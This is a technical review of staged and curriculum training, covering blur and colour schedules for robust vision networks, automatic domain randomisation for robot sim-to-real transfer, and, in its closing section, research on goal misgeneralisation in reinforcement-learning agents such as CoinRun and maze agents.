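In the conference abstract *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, Cheon and Paik (2025) describe a test of staged training against shortcuts. They trained networks on pictures in which a misleading cue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, usually matched the correct answer. Networks that started with grey, blurred pictures did significantly better than conventionally trained ones when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The abstract doesn't mention any network trained on a mix of grey and colour pictures throughout. Such a mix would also make colour an unreliable guide, so it might have worked as well.

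In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a staged colour schedule with shuffled and reversed versions. They trained networks without labels on videos that circle around single objects, such as cups and motorcycles, and then trained a simple classifier on the networks' features. The colour schedule has five stages lasting 10, 7, 6, 5 and 2 passes. Pictures keep 20% to 36% of their colour in the first stage and 84% to 100% in the last. The shuffled version pools the pictures from all five stages and draws every batch from that pool at random. The reversed version runs the schedule backwards and ends on nearly grey pictures.

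These are the corruption errors for one of the networks. They are relative to AlexNet's, unlike Raj and colleagues' percentages.

| Colour schedule | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| Shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

Training on pictures with weakened colour lowered the error by 3.5 points even when they were shown in random order. Showing them in developmental order lowered it by another 2.5 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that the natural order matters, and they report that staged training also beat shuffled training for blur and for three other networks.

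However, the networks finished training on different pictures. The staged network spent its last passes on pictures with nearly full colour, like those in the test. The shuffled network was still seeing mostly faded pictures when training stopped. If the pool contains each stage in proportion to its length, only about 7% of the pooled pictures came from the most colourful stage. The reversed network finished with ten passes over nearly grey pictures. Networks that do best on the kind of pictures they saw most recently would rank in this order even if a grey start did not help.

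The same tendency could explain why Yoshihara and colleagues seem to contradict Cai and colleagues. Yoshihara and colleagues tested their networks on blurred pictures, and the mixed network, which saw blur until the end of training, did best. Cai and colleagues tested mostly on pictures with normal colour, and the network that finished training on nearly normal colour did best.

One of Cai and colleagues' checks counts against the explanation that only a colourful ending matters. They kept the grey-to-colour order but swapped the lengths of the stages, so the network spent less time on grey pictures and more on colourful ones. If the explanation were right, this should have helped, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 62.8% to 59.8%. For this check they used only one network and did not measure corruption error, but the result suggests that training on the faded pictures helped.

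Two training settings changed along with the pictures. The learning rate rose during the first ten passes and then fell, so the greyest pictures came while it was rising in the staged run and when it was near its lowest in the reversed run. The same picture could therefore change the weights by very different amounts in the two runs. The other setting was the temperature in SimCLR, one of the two training methods, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on telling very similar pictures apart. Cai and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 over the five stages, but they list no temperatures for the shuffled and reversed runs. The temperature change can't be the whole explanation, because staged training also did better with DINO, the other method, which used fixed temperatures.

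### When both runs end on standard pictures

Cai and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to removing the confound. For the first 30 passes, one group of networks trained on pictures that gradually gained sharpness and colour, while another got the same mixture in random order. Both groups then trained for 70 passes on pictures with the usual random alterations. A third group had standard training throughout. The training pictures came from a camera on one child's head, about 35,000 frames in all. These are the corruption errors on pictures from the same child, for two training methods and two network designs:

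| Method and network | Staged, then standard | Shuffled, then standard | Standard throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| DINO, transformer | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.4 | 100.3 | 91.8 |

The staged networks outperformed the shuffled ones every time, by 5 to 20 points. At first sight, this is strong evidence that order matters, since all the networks finished training with a long stretch of standard images.

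But the pictures may not have been the only difference. The staged networks also trained with a temporal objective for all 100 passes. This objective rewards a network for representing neighbouring video frames in a similar way. Cai and colleagues describe the shuffled networks as moving on to standard training and do not mention the temporal objective. In an earlier experiment, the objective on its own raised clean accuracy and lowered corruption error, so if the shuffled networks lacked it, they would have had a disadvantage unrelated to order.

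The results give some reason to suspect that the shuffled network was trained without the temporal objective. With that objective, it would have had two advantages over standard training, the objective itself and the degraded images, yet it did worse in three of the four rows. But shuffling may have done enough harm to outweigh both advantages, and the published figures can't rule that out.

Some of the shuffled networks also failed to learn properly. In another experiment, with videos of 50 kinds of object, the shuffled DINO transformer recognised only 17% of clean pictures, while the staged and standard versions both recognised 80%. Such a network has a high corruption error because it can hardly recognise anything. Staging made the least difference to the SimCLR transformer trained on ten kinds of object. Its corruption error was 68.0 after staged training, 70.0 after shuffled training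 and 67.8 after standard training, so staging was no better than standard training. The size of the benefit thus depends heavily on the network and the data.

The staged SimCLR ResNet was also better at recognizing the child's clean pictures, getting 63.0% right against 56.3% for the shuffled one. Some of its nine-point advantage in corruption error would follow from that alone, but Cai and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness.

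### Costs and corruptions that got worse

Staged blur usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, sometimes by more than it raises accuracy on corrupted ones. For a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories, Raj and colleagues' schedule raised the error on clean pictures from 11.0% to 16.0% and lowered corruption error only from 51.9% to 49.0%. The trade-off was much better for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, where clean error rose by 3.8 points and corruption error fell by 8.3. With ConvNeXt, a more recent design, both changes were about 0.6 points. Stronger initial blur raised clean error further.

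Lu and colleagues could choose how much accuracy to give up. The version with a shape bias of 0.83 on their larger picture collection lost 4.3 points of accuracy. A faster schedule with a milder effect reached a shape bias of 0.70 and gained 2 points, so staged training does not always reduce accuracy. Cai and colleagues' staged networks were often more accurate than standard ones, but not always. With 50 kinds of object, the staged DINO ResNet scored 80.1% on clean pictures and the standard one 85.0%, although their corruption errors were almost the same.

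Average corruption error also hides cases where training on degraded images does harm. Raj and colleagues' staged networks got worse at recognising pictures with altered brightness or contrast. The researchers suspect that blur removes the little detail that survives in dark pictures. Mixing has a similar weakness, since Jang and Tong's strong blur did not help with reduced contrast, altered colour saturation, spatter, fog, frost or snow. Training on blurred images seems to help mainly with damage to fine detail, whatever the schedule.

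Lu and colleagues' contrast stage might help with these weak points, and it did help with snow and rain. But the 16 kinds of damage they tested did not include fog or changes in brightness or contrast, so their results don't show whether it solves the problem.

A preference for shape did not always help networks recognise shapes, either. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the staged SimCLR ResNet had the highest shape bias of its group but recognised only 41% of black silhouettes, against 51% for the shuffled network and 54% for the standard one. The test used three categories, so the figures are rough.

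### An experiment that would settle the question

To isolate order, an experimenter would first prepare a fixed set of pictures with reduced acuity, contrast and colour, including some that are barely altered. Five groups of networks with the same initial weights would then train for the same number of steps:

| Group | First part of training | Last part of training |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Most degraded pictures first | Clean pictures |
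| Shuffled | The same pictures in random order | The same clean pictures |
| Reversed | The same pictures, least degraded first | The same clean pictures |
| Clean | Undegraded copies of those pictures | The same clean pictures |
| Mixed | Pictures from both parts in random order | Continues the same mixture |

The first three groups would see identical pictures and finish in the same way, so any difference between them would come from order. The mixed group would also see the same pictures, but without a clean ending. It belongs in the experiment because engineers would normally mix throughout instead of staging, and because mixing did well in the blur experiments.

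Everything else has to match across the groups, including the loss and any temporal objective or temperature it uses. The learning rate should stay constant during the first part, so that early and late pictures have an equal chance to change the weights, and every group should start the last part at the same rate. The experimenter should also rerun the staged, shuffled and reversed groups with 20% of the last part replaced by replayed pictures, the same ones for each group. This would show whether order matters only when a network can forget what it learned earlier.

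An experimenter should also tune the rival schedules equally. Lu and colleagues chose their staged versions from 48 combinations of settings, and Cai and colleagues searched for the best length of the staged period. A similar search over how many pictures to degrade, and how strongly, might improve the mixed group just as much. All this tuning would have to use corruptions that are not in the final test.

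The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. To detect a true difference d between two groups four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

n = 2 · (2.8 · s / d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. If s were 0.5 points, confirming Raj and colleagues' difference of 0.44 points would take about 20 runs per group. A difference as large as those in Cai and colleagues' two-phase test would show up with very few.

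The final test should report results for each kind of corruption separately, along with clean accuracy, effective robustness and results on at least one natural shift, such as the re-collected ImageNet. Shortcut tests like Cheon and Paik's are also worth adding, because order is most likely to matter when several solutions fit the training data.

If the staged networks beat the shuffled ones after the same clean ending, the order of the pictures makes networks more robust. If the two groups tie and both beat the clean group, the improvement comes from the degraded pictures, whatever their order. Varying the length of the clean ending would show whether an advantage lasts or fades with further training. The mixed group could still beat all the others, and then staging would be the wrong choice even if order had an effect.

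## Does widening the range step by step help robots?

For a robot that learns in a simulator, staged training usually means widening the range of conditions as the robot improves. If the robot then works in the real world, staging could have made the wide range possible to learn, made it quicker to learn, or made the robot more robust than one trained on the same final range from the start. Testing each possibility requires a different comparison.

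### Why a fixed range is hard to choose

In ordinary domain randomisation, engineers choose the ranges before training and keep them fixed. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tried narrow, wide and carefully tuned ranges for a walking humanoid robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ones and 0.20 m/s with tuned ones. The ranges hardly affected sideways speed and turning, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem.

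Narrow ranges leave out conditions the real robot will meet, while wide ones can make the task too hard to learn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes two less obvious problems with wide ranges. A controller that has to work on very different robots may make all of them move cautiously, including the one it will actually run on. Implausible combinations of settings can teach the robot to ignore differences that matter.

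In *AffordSim* (2026), robot models learned from simulated demonstrations to put a banana on a plate and were then tested on a real arm, with the objects' positions varying within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in one of ten attempts after training with fixed positions, three after training with a 10 cm range, and five with a 20 cm range. A 30 cm range gave four successes, despite more than twice as many demonstrations as the 20 cm range. With ten attempts each, the small differences mean little, but the gains had levelled off by 30 cm.

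Good ranges can also go out of date. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports a new test of a controller from OpenAI's earlier work. That work used hand-tuned ranges to train a robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The controller had originally averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but it averaged 4.0 on the newer set-up, presumably because the hardware and the simulator had changed.

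### Automatic domain randomisation

Akkaya and colleagues' solution was to let the learner's own performance set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, works as follows:

1. Every range starts as a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The software picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws all the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
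3. The controller attempts the task, and the software records how many successes it achieves.
4. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, the software averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, that end moves outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, the end moves inwards. In between, it stays where it is.

Other practice runs draw every parameter from its current range, and the controller learns from both kinds of run. Testing at the edge of a range makes sense because a controller that can handle the largest cube so far can probably handle the medium-sized ones.

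Suppose the size of the Rubik's cube starts at 5.7 cm, the step is 0.1 cm, and the thresholds are 20 and 10 successes. If the controller averages 23 successes at the upper end of the range, that end moves to 5.8 cm, and practice runs now use cubes between 5.7 and 5.8 cm. If it then averages 14 at 5.8 cm, the range stays the same and training continues. Later the average at 5.8 cm might drop to 8 because the ranges for friction and gravity have widened and made every run harder. The upper end would then go back to 5.7 cm. By the end of OpenAI's actual training, cube size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s² (it is 9.8 on Earth).

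To measure how far all the ranges have widened, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the distribution. For d parameters with ranges from lᵢ to hᵢ, it is

H = (1/d) · Σ log(hᵢ − lᵢ)

where log is the natural logarithm. Doubling the cube's range from 0.85 to 1.7 cm adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. Doubling every range raises H itself by 0.69. The absolute value depends on the units, so a negative entropy means nothing in particular, but differences are easy to interpret. If one set of ranges has an entropy 0.47 higher than another, its ranges are on average e^0.47, or 1.6, times as wide.

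Unlike the blur schedules, this curriculum has some replay built in, which matters for forgetting. A range that grows from 5.7 cm to 4.9–6.6 cm still contains 5.7 cm, so the early conditions become rarer but never disappear.

### Automatic ranges against hand-chosen ones

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on the block task, where a trial ends after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand drops the block or takes too long. They ran each controller through 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand. The early, middle and late rows in the table come from different points in a single automatic run.

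| Training ranges | Entropy | Training time | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | at most −0.348 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | −0.881 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | −0.135 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 0.126 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest run | 0.393 | longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

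The fairest comparison is between the controller trained on hand-chosen ranges and the one trained on the late automatic ranges, since both trained for the same time with the same settings. The first did slightly better in simulation, but the test there used the ranges it had trained on. On the real hand, the second averaged nearly five times as many successes.

This is good evidence that setting the ranges automatically helps, but only weak evidence that widening them in stages does. The late automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-chosen ones, so the extra variety could explain the whole gain. OpenAI also had not retuned the hand-chosen ranges for its new hardware. On the old hardware, hand-tuned ranges had given 18.8 successes, more than the late automatic controller achieved. Only the largest automatic run clearly beat that figure, and it had more training as well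 as wider ranges.

### Staged ranges against fixed wide ones

Once the automatic method has found a good wide range, an engineer could train a new controller on that range from the start. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by taking four sets of ranges from their earlier automatic runs, from small to extra large, and training a new controller on each with the ranges fixed. A fifth controller started with no variation and widened its ranges automatically. The researchers trained all five for the same time and tested them throughout in simulation on the old hand-chosen ranges.

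Staging made training faster, with the staged controller reaching a high score much sooner than any of the others. Among the fixed ranges, wider ones took longer to learn. Akkaya and colleagues also hypothesize that, on a hard enough task with wide enough ranges, a controller starting from scratch would never earn enough reward to learn anything. They did not try these controllers on the real hand, so the experiment doesn't show which would have been most robust there.

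Hermann, Argus and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control*, developed a similar method at about the same time. A single number δ between 0 and 1 scales how much the camera, colours, lighting and physics vary. If the robot succeeds more than 60% of the time, δ rises by 0.002, and if it succeeds less than 40% of the time, δ falls by the same amount. A second number controls practice runs that begin partway through a human demonstration, at first close to the goal and then gradually nearer the beginning of the task.

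The researchers compared this with a version that kept the same demonstrations but set everything else to maximum difficulty throughout. They always tested at maximum difficulty. They conclude that too much variation at the start slows learning and might prevent it. With the adaptive schedule, a real arm stacked small blocks in 12 of 20 attempts and put a block in a box in 17 of 20. Controllers from non-adaptive curricula did not transfer to the real arm, so the pace of a curriculum can matter as much as having one. The difficulty settings also included factors such as how bouncy the blocks were, so the experiment tested more than a wider range of appearances and physics.

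### Solving the cube

The Rubik's cube was a much harder test. Ordinary software works out the moves, and the robot hand has to carry them out. Each trial began with a solved cube and a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips that bring a new face to the top. Scrambling a cube this way is as hard for the hand as solving it. There were ten trials per row:

| Training | Average successful moves | Completed half the scramble | Completed all of it |
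|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, best controller | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best controller, using cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In every row except the last, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned. The often-quoted success rates of 60% and 20% therefore depended on those sensors, and the 20% was two trials out of ten.

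With equal training time, the controller trained with the automatic method completed about two more moves than the one trained with hand-chosen ranges, and neither came close to completing half the scramble. The later controllers trained for months, on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience in total, while the researchers also improved the simulator and changed the network. Wider ranges also don't explain all of the difference in performance. The best controller averaged nine more moves than the other long-trained one, although its ranges were only about 1% wider, and further training or luck could explain that gap.

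Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still flip the cube and turn its faces, although its training had included none of these disturbances. This suggests some robustness beyond the training ranges, but the researchers did not record success rates.

### Diversity and a memory that adapts

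OpenAI attributes the transfer to the real hand mostly to the diversity of the simulated worlds used in training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) hypothesises that, with enough variety, a controller with memory has to learn to work out which world it is in and adjust while it is running. The reasoning is that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every simulated world, and no single way of moving works in all of them. Chen and colleagues' theory of domain randomisation relies on the same kind of controller.

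Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the controller's memory partway through, the next flips took longer and then sped up again. Changing the simulated physics partway through had a similar effect and caused more failures. The controller could also adjust to a joint that stopped working, though it never fully recovered its speed.

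They also trained a small network to predict from the controller's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were little better than guessing, but after a few seconds of handling they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%. The controller's training had not required it to record either property.

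The evidence that the controller adapts is convincing, but it doesn't show that staging caused the adaptation, because Akkaya and colleagues ran these tests only on controllers trained with automatic ranges. They describe staging as a way to reach a very diverse training distribution, and they attribute the robustness to that diversity combined with the controller's memory. This explanation fits the variety view better than the idea that early simplicity leaves a lasting benefit.

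### Maximising the entropy of the range

Automatic domain randomisation uses its practice runs inefficiently. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, point out that each test can change at most one end of one range, and that about half the training in OpenAI's version took place at the edges. Their method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the ranges together. If ν is the distribution of simulator settings, it solves

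maximise the entropy of ν, subject to P(success) ≥ α

With α = 0.5, the method makes the settings as varied as possible while the robot still succeeds at least half the time. Each update may change ν, the distribution of settings, only slightly. To predict the success rate under a new distribution, the method reuses recent practice runs, giving more weight to those with settings that would become more common. If the robot's success rate drops below α, the method first searches for a nearby distribution on which the robot does better.

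Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a motorised cart that has to balance on a slope. If the motor can push only half as hard as gravity pulls, the cart can't hold its position on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, however well it learns. With a fixed range of −90 to 90 degrees, two thirds of the practice runs would be on impossible slopes. DORAEMON widens the range until failures on too-steep slopes bring the success rate down to α. A gradual method can therefore do better than a fixed one partly because it ends up with a more sensible range.

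For a real test, a robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The researchers varied 17 settings, including the box's mass and centre of mass, and gave each method 30 trials on the real arm:

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| OpenAI's automatic method | 30.5% | 26.7% |
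| LSDR, an earlier gradual method | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% |

The ten controllers that trained on the full range learned nothing useful and did even worse than controllers trained with no variation. This is the clearest evidence that staging can make training feasible, which Akkaya and colleagues had only suspected. But a moderate fixed range might have worked, since these controllers trained on the widest range the researchers considered.

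### Terrain curricula for walking robots

Staging is routine in training for legged robots. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) describes a common version. Each of many simulated robots starts on a random type of terrain at one of ten levels of difficulty. A robot that manages to walk off its patch of ground moves up a level, and one that fails moves down. *TactileStep* (2026) arranges the ground in a grid with 20 columns for the terrain types and ten rows for difficulty. In row r, the difficulty is

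d = (r + η) / 10

where η is a random number between 0 and 1, so row 6 contains ground with difficulties between 0.6 and 0.7. In this scheme, robots move up or down according to how well they keep to the requested speed.

One network controls all the robots. At any moment it may be learning from some robots on gentle ground and others on high steps, so this kind of curriculum is a mixture of difficulties whose average changes with the network's skill.

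Some schedules widen physical ranges too. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot first with a fixed load and eventually with loads that varied over a range of 6 kg. The ground changed from flat to bumps and dips of up to 2.5 cm, and the highest requested speed rose from 0.8 to 3.5 m/s. The schedule advanced whenever the robot's errors in speed and direction were small enough. Without a curriculum, training on wide ranges of commands or disturbances tended to find poor solutions or break down. The real robot later ran outdoors at 3.45 m/s. But the schedule also phased in penalties for wasted energy and slipping feet, so the wider ranges were only part of what changed.

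In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (November 2026), removing the gradual introduction of slopes cut a small two-legged robot's total reward from 6.96 to 4.59. Most of the loss came from the reward for staying upright. The paper attributes this to the robot facing slopes too soon and never learning to correct its tilt. Because these are rewards in simulation, they suggest that staging helped the robot learn the skill but don't show how well the skill holds up under distribution shift.

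These schedules depend on someone knowing what is difficult. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hand-designed schedules usually increase a single quantity, such as the size of obstacles or the requested speed. The difficulty of a rocky hillside may not depend on any single quantity. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) instead trains a second model to estimate how hard each route across a map is for the robot's current controller, and uses the estimates to choose new routes. This method raised the success rate by 56.3% over training without a curriculum, and on the hardest terrain it did 18.5% better than a hand-designed curriculum.

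### Staged widening in current robot models

Researchers who train robots on camera images often use staging simply to keep training stable. In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2024) gradually increased the visual variation because too much noise could make training break down. Their controllers succeeded in 60.7% of real-world trials, compared with 7.2% for a rival method. They tested which parts of the system mattered by removing its method for combining camera views and its viewpoint correction, but they left the curriculum in place, so the result is not evidence for staging.

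*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for widening its ranges gradually. It waits until the robot succeeds often enough without variation. After T more practice runs, the variation has reached a share

1 − λ^T

of its full size, where λ is slightly less than 1. With λ = 0.99, the share is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. The ranges widen fastest at the start, and after that the schedule doesn't check whether the robot is keeping up. *HORIZON* (2026) is more cautious. It saves a copy of the controller before widening the physical ranges, so it can return to that copy if the new range proves too hard. It also cites evidence that wider variation in physics does not always help four-legged robots walk.

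Large pretrained robot models have begun to use staged widening as well. In August 2026, Kowshik and colleagues applied it to models that had learned a task from one demonstration and then practised on their own. These models did well when objects were in their usual places, but often failed when someone moved them. The researchers therefore continued the practice with objects up to 5 cm from their usual positions, then up to 10 cm, then up to 20 cm. A model moved to the next stage once it succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table shows average success on two tasks:

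| Training | Objects moved up to 5 cm | Objects moved up to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, then practice | 51.0% | 18.3% |
| The same, then staged widening | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| 50 demonstrations, no practice | 89.3% | 72.3% |

The improvement at 10 cm was large and needed no further demonstrations, but it was uneven. Success at putting two moka pots on a stove rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, while the rate for putting two food items in a basket rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%. The basket model was still far below 60% at 10 cm, so it was presumably never trained at 20 cm.

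The staged model had both more practice and more varied practice than the model before widening. Kowshik and colleagues don't report a model that practised with the full 20 cm range from the start, or one that spent the extra time with objects in their usual places. Their result shows that a model can extend its skill by practising on a wider range of positions, but it can't show how much the stages contributed.

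### More robust at the same final range?

If a staged run and a fixed run end with the same range, they end with the same objective. The staged controller can then be better only if the fixed run hasn't finished learning or the two runs converge to different solutions.

Tiboni and colleagues come closest to testing this. On six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method, they measured success over the full range of settings. DORAEMON always beat training on the full range from the start. The test didn't put the controllers trained that way at a disadvantage, because they had trained on exactly those conditions throughout. On some tasks DORAEMON also ended up using the full range, so a better final range can't explain its advantage there.

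But the controllers trained on a fixed range might still have caught up with more training, since Akkaya and colleagues had found that controllers take longer to learn from wide fixed ranges. Widening the range also has risks. On two of the six tasks, DORAEMON's success rate declined later in training, probably because the range had grown to include settings that were too hard or even impossible. The test also covered only conditions inside the training range, so it can't show which controller copes better with conditions outside it.

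To find out whether staging itself makes a robot more robust, researchers would have to train both controllers until neither improves, then test them on settings outside the shared range. None of these studies did so. It would also help to train a control on the same settings in shuffled order. If it did as well as the staged controller, the benefit would come from the larger share of easy settings rather than their order.

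Automatic widening helped OpenAI's vision networks only a little. With about the same training time, the average error on real pictures fell from 8.5 to 7.9 mm in position and from 5.2 to 5.1 degrees in orientation. The networks learned to locate the block in simulated pictures that came with the right answers, so even a network that had just started training got useful feedback on the most heavily altered ones. A small gain is what one would expect if staging mainly helps learners that would otherwise earn too little reward to improve.

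## Do adaptive curricula teach the intended goal?

A robot that fails under distribution shift may have lost its skill, or it may still be skilled but pursuing a goal its trainers didn't intend. Both count as failures in a success rate, but they need different remedies. A curriculum that only improves skill could make the second kind of failure worse, because a more capable agent can do more in pursuit of the wrong goal.

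Researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. After a distribution shift, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were trying to earn a different reward. Goal misgeneralisation is the counterpart of shortcut learning for systems that act.

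### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. Software generates a different level each time, so the agent can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so nothing in the data favoured the intended goal.

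An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often by accident, so its failure can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Agents learned other wrong goals in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when they became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including ones it had no use for.

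Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for whether an agent is still pursuing a goal. If τ is the agent's sequence of moves after the shift, the test asks whether

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the average probability of those moves among agents that pursue some goal, and p_device(τ) is the average among mechanical rules that pursue none. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed under this test, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a 6.7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge whether an agent is goal-directed by watching its behaviour.

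More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level, so the variety didn't have to cover the whole range. Variety helped less in a maze experiment. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

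These remedies did not use staged training, but each required someone to notice that the coin or the cheese never moved during training. An adaptive curriculum might find such gaps automatically.

### Choosing situations by regret

Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the best reward possible there:

regret(agent, situation) = best possible reward − agent's reward

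Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to decide what an agent should practise. The trainer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a second process selects the settings where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score.

Picking the situations with the lowest reward instead leads to mazes with no route to the goal, from which the agent learns nothing. Regret in an impossible maze is zero because no agent could do better, so a second process that selects for high regret would not choose it. Low-reward training can work if the trainer limits how much the second process may change the situations. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) gradually widened such a limit in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* and report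 24.1% more reward on average than with the methods they compared. Their tests measured skill under disturbance, not whether the agent had learned the intended goal.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible reward. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, substitutes a second agent that trains alongside the first:

1. A third network designs a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls.
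2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The software estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score.
4. The first agent trains to reduce this number, while the second agent and the designer train to increase it.

If quicker solutions earn more reward, the largest regret comes from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the first agent improves, without anyone defining difficulty. In the experiments, the mazes began with few walls and short routes and became steadily more complex.

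Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that a person had designed, with 50 trials for each method:

| How training mazes were chosen | "Labyrinth" solved | "Maze" solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest reward | 10% | 0% |
| Highest regret | 40% | 18% |

The differences are large, but they don't show that the rising difficulty caused them. Walls placed at random rarely form corridors, so only the regret-trained agents had much practice with anything like a real maze. No agent in the comparison trained on the same mazes in shuffled order.

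### Cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether choosing situations by regret also teaches the intended goal. In their main example, a simulated mouse searches a maze of 13 by 13 squares for cheese. The reward for reaching the cheese is 1, reduced slightly the longer the mouse takes. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, but the mouse might instead learn the *proxy goal* of reaching the corner.

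Their theory depends on which mazes distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal. A maze *distinguishes* the goals by C if some behaviour that is best for the proxy goal earns over C less than the best possible reward for the true goal. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, for example, the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. The definition requires only "some behaviour" because another corner-seeking mouse might cross the cheese on its way. A maze does not distinguish the goals at all if every behaviour that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner.

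Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in use. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to zero, and does the most harm when β is close to one.

### One maze in a thousand

Training never finds a perfect agent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it stops at any agent whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. They compare two kinds of score. Ordinary training, including domain randomisation, maximises the average reward over a fixed distribution of mazes, while regret-based training minimises the regret in the worst maze, or mixture of mazes, that the second process can find.

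Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some agent within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly, and once deployed, its average reward is more than βC below the best possible.

Suppose one training maze in 1,000 distinguishes the goals (α = 0.001) and the tolerance is 1% (ε = 0.01). A mouse that always heads for the corner gets full reward in 999 mazes. In the remaining one it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most

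0.001 × 1 = 0.001

This is only a tenth of the tolerance, so training may stop there. Now suppose that in use 90% of mazes distinguish the goals, each by 0.8. The same mouse can then lose more than

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

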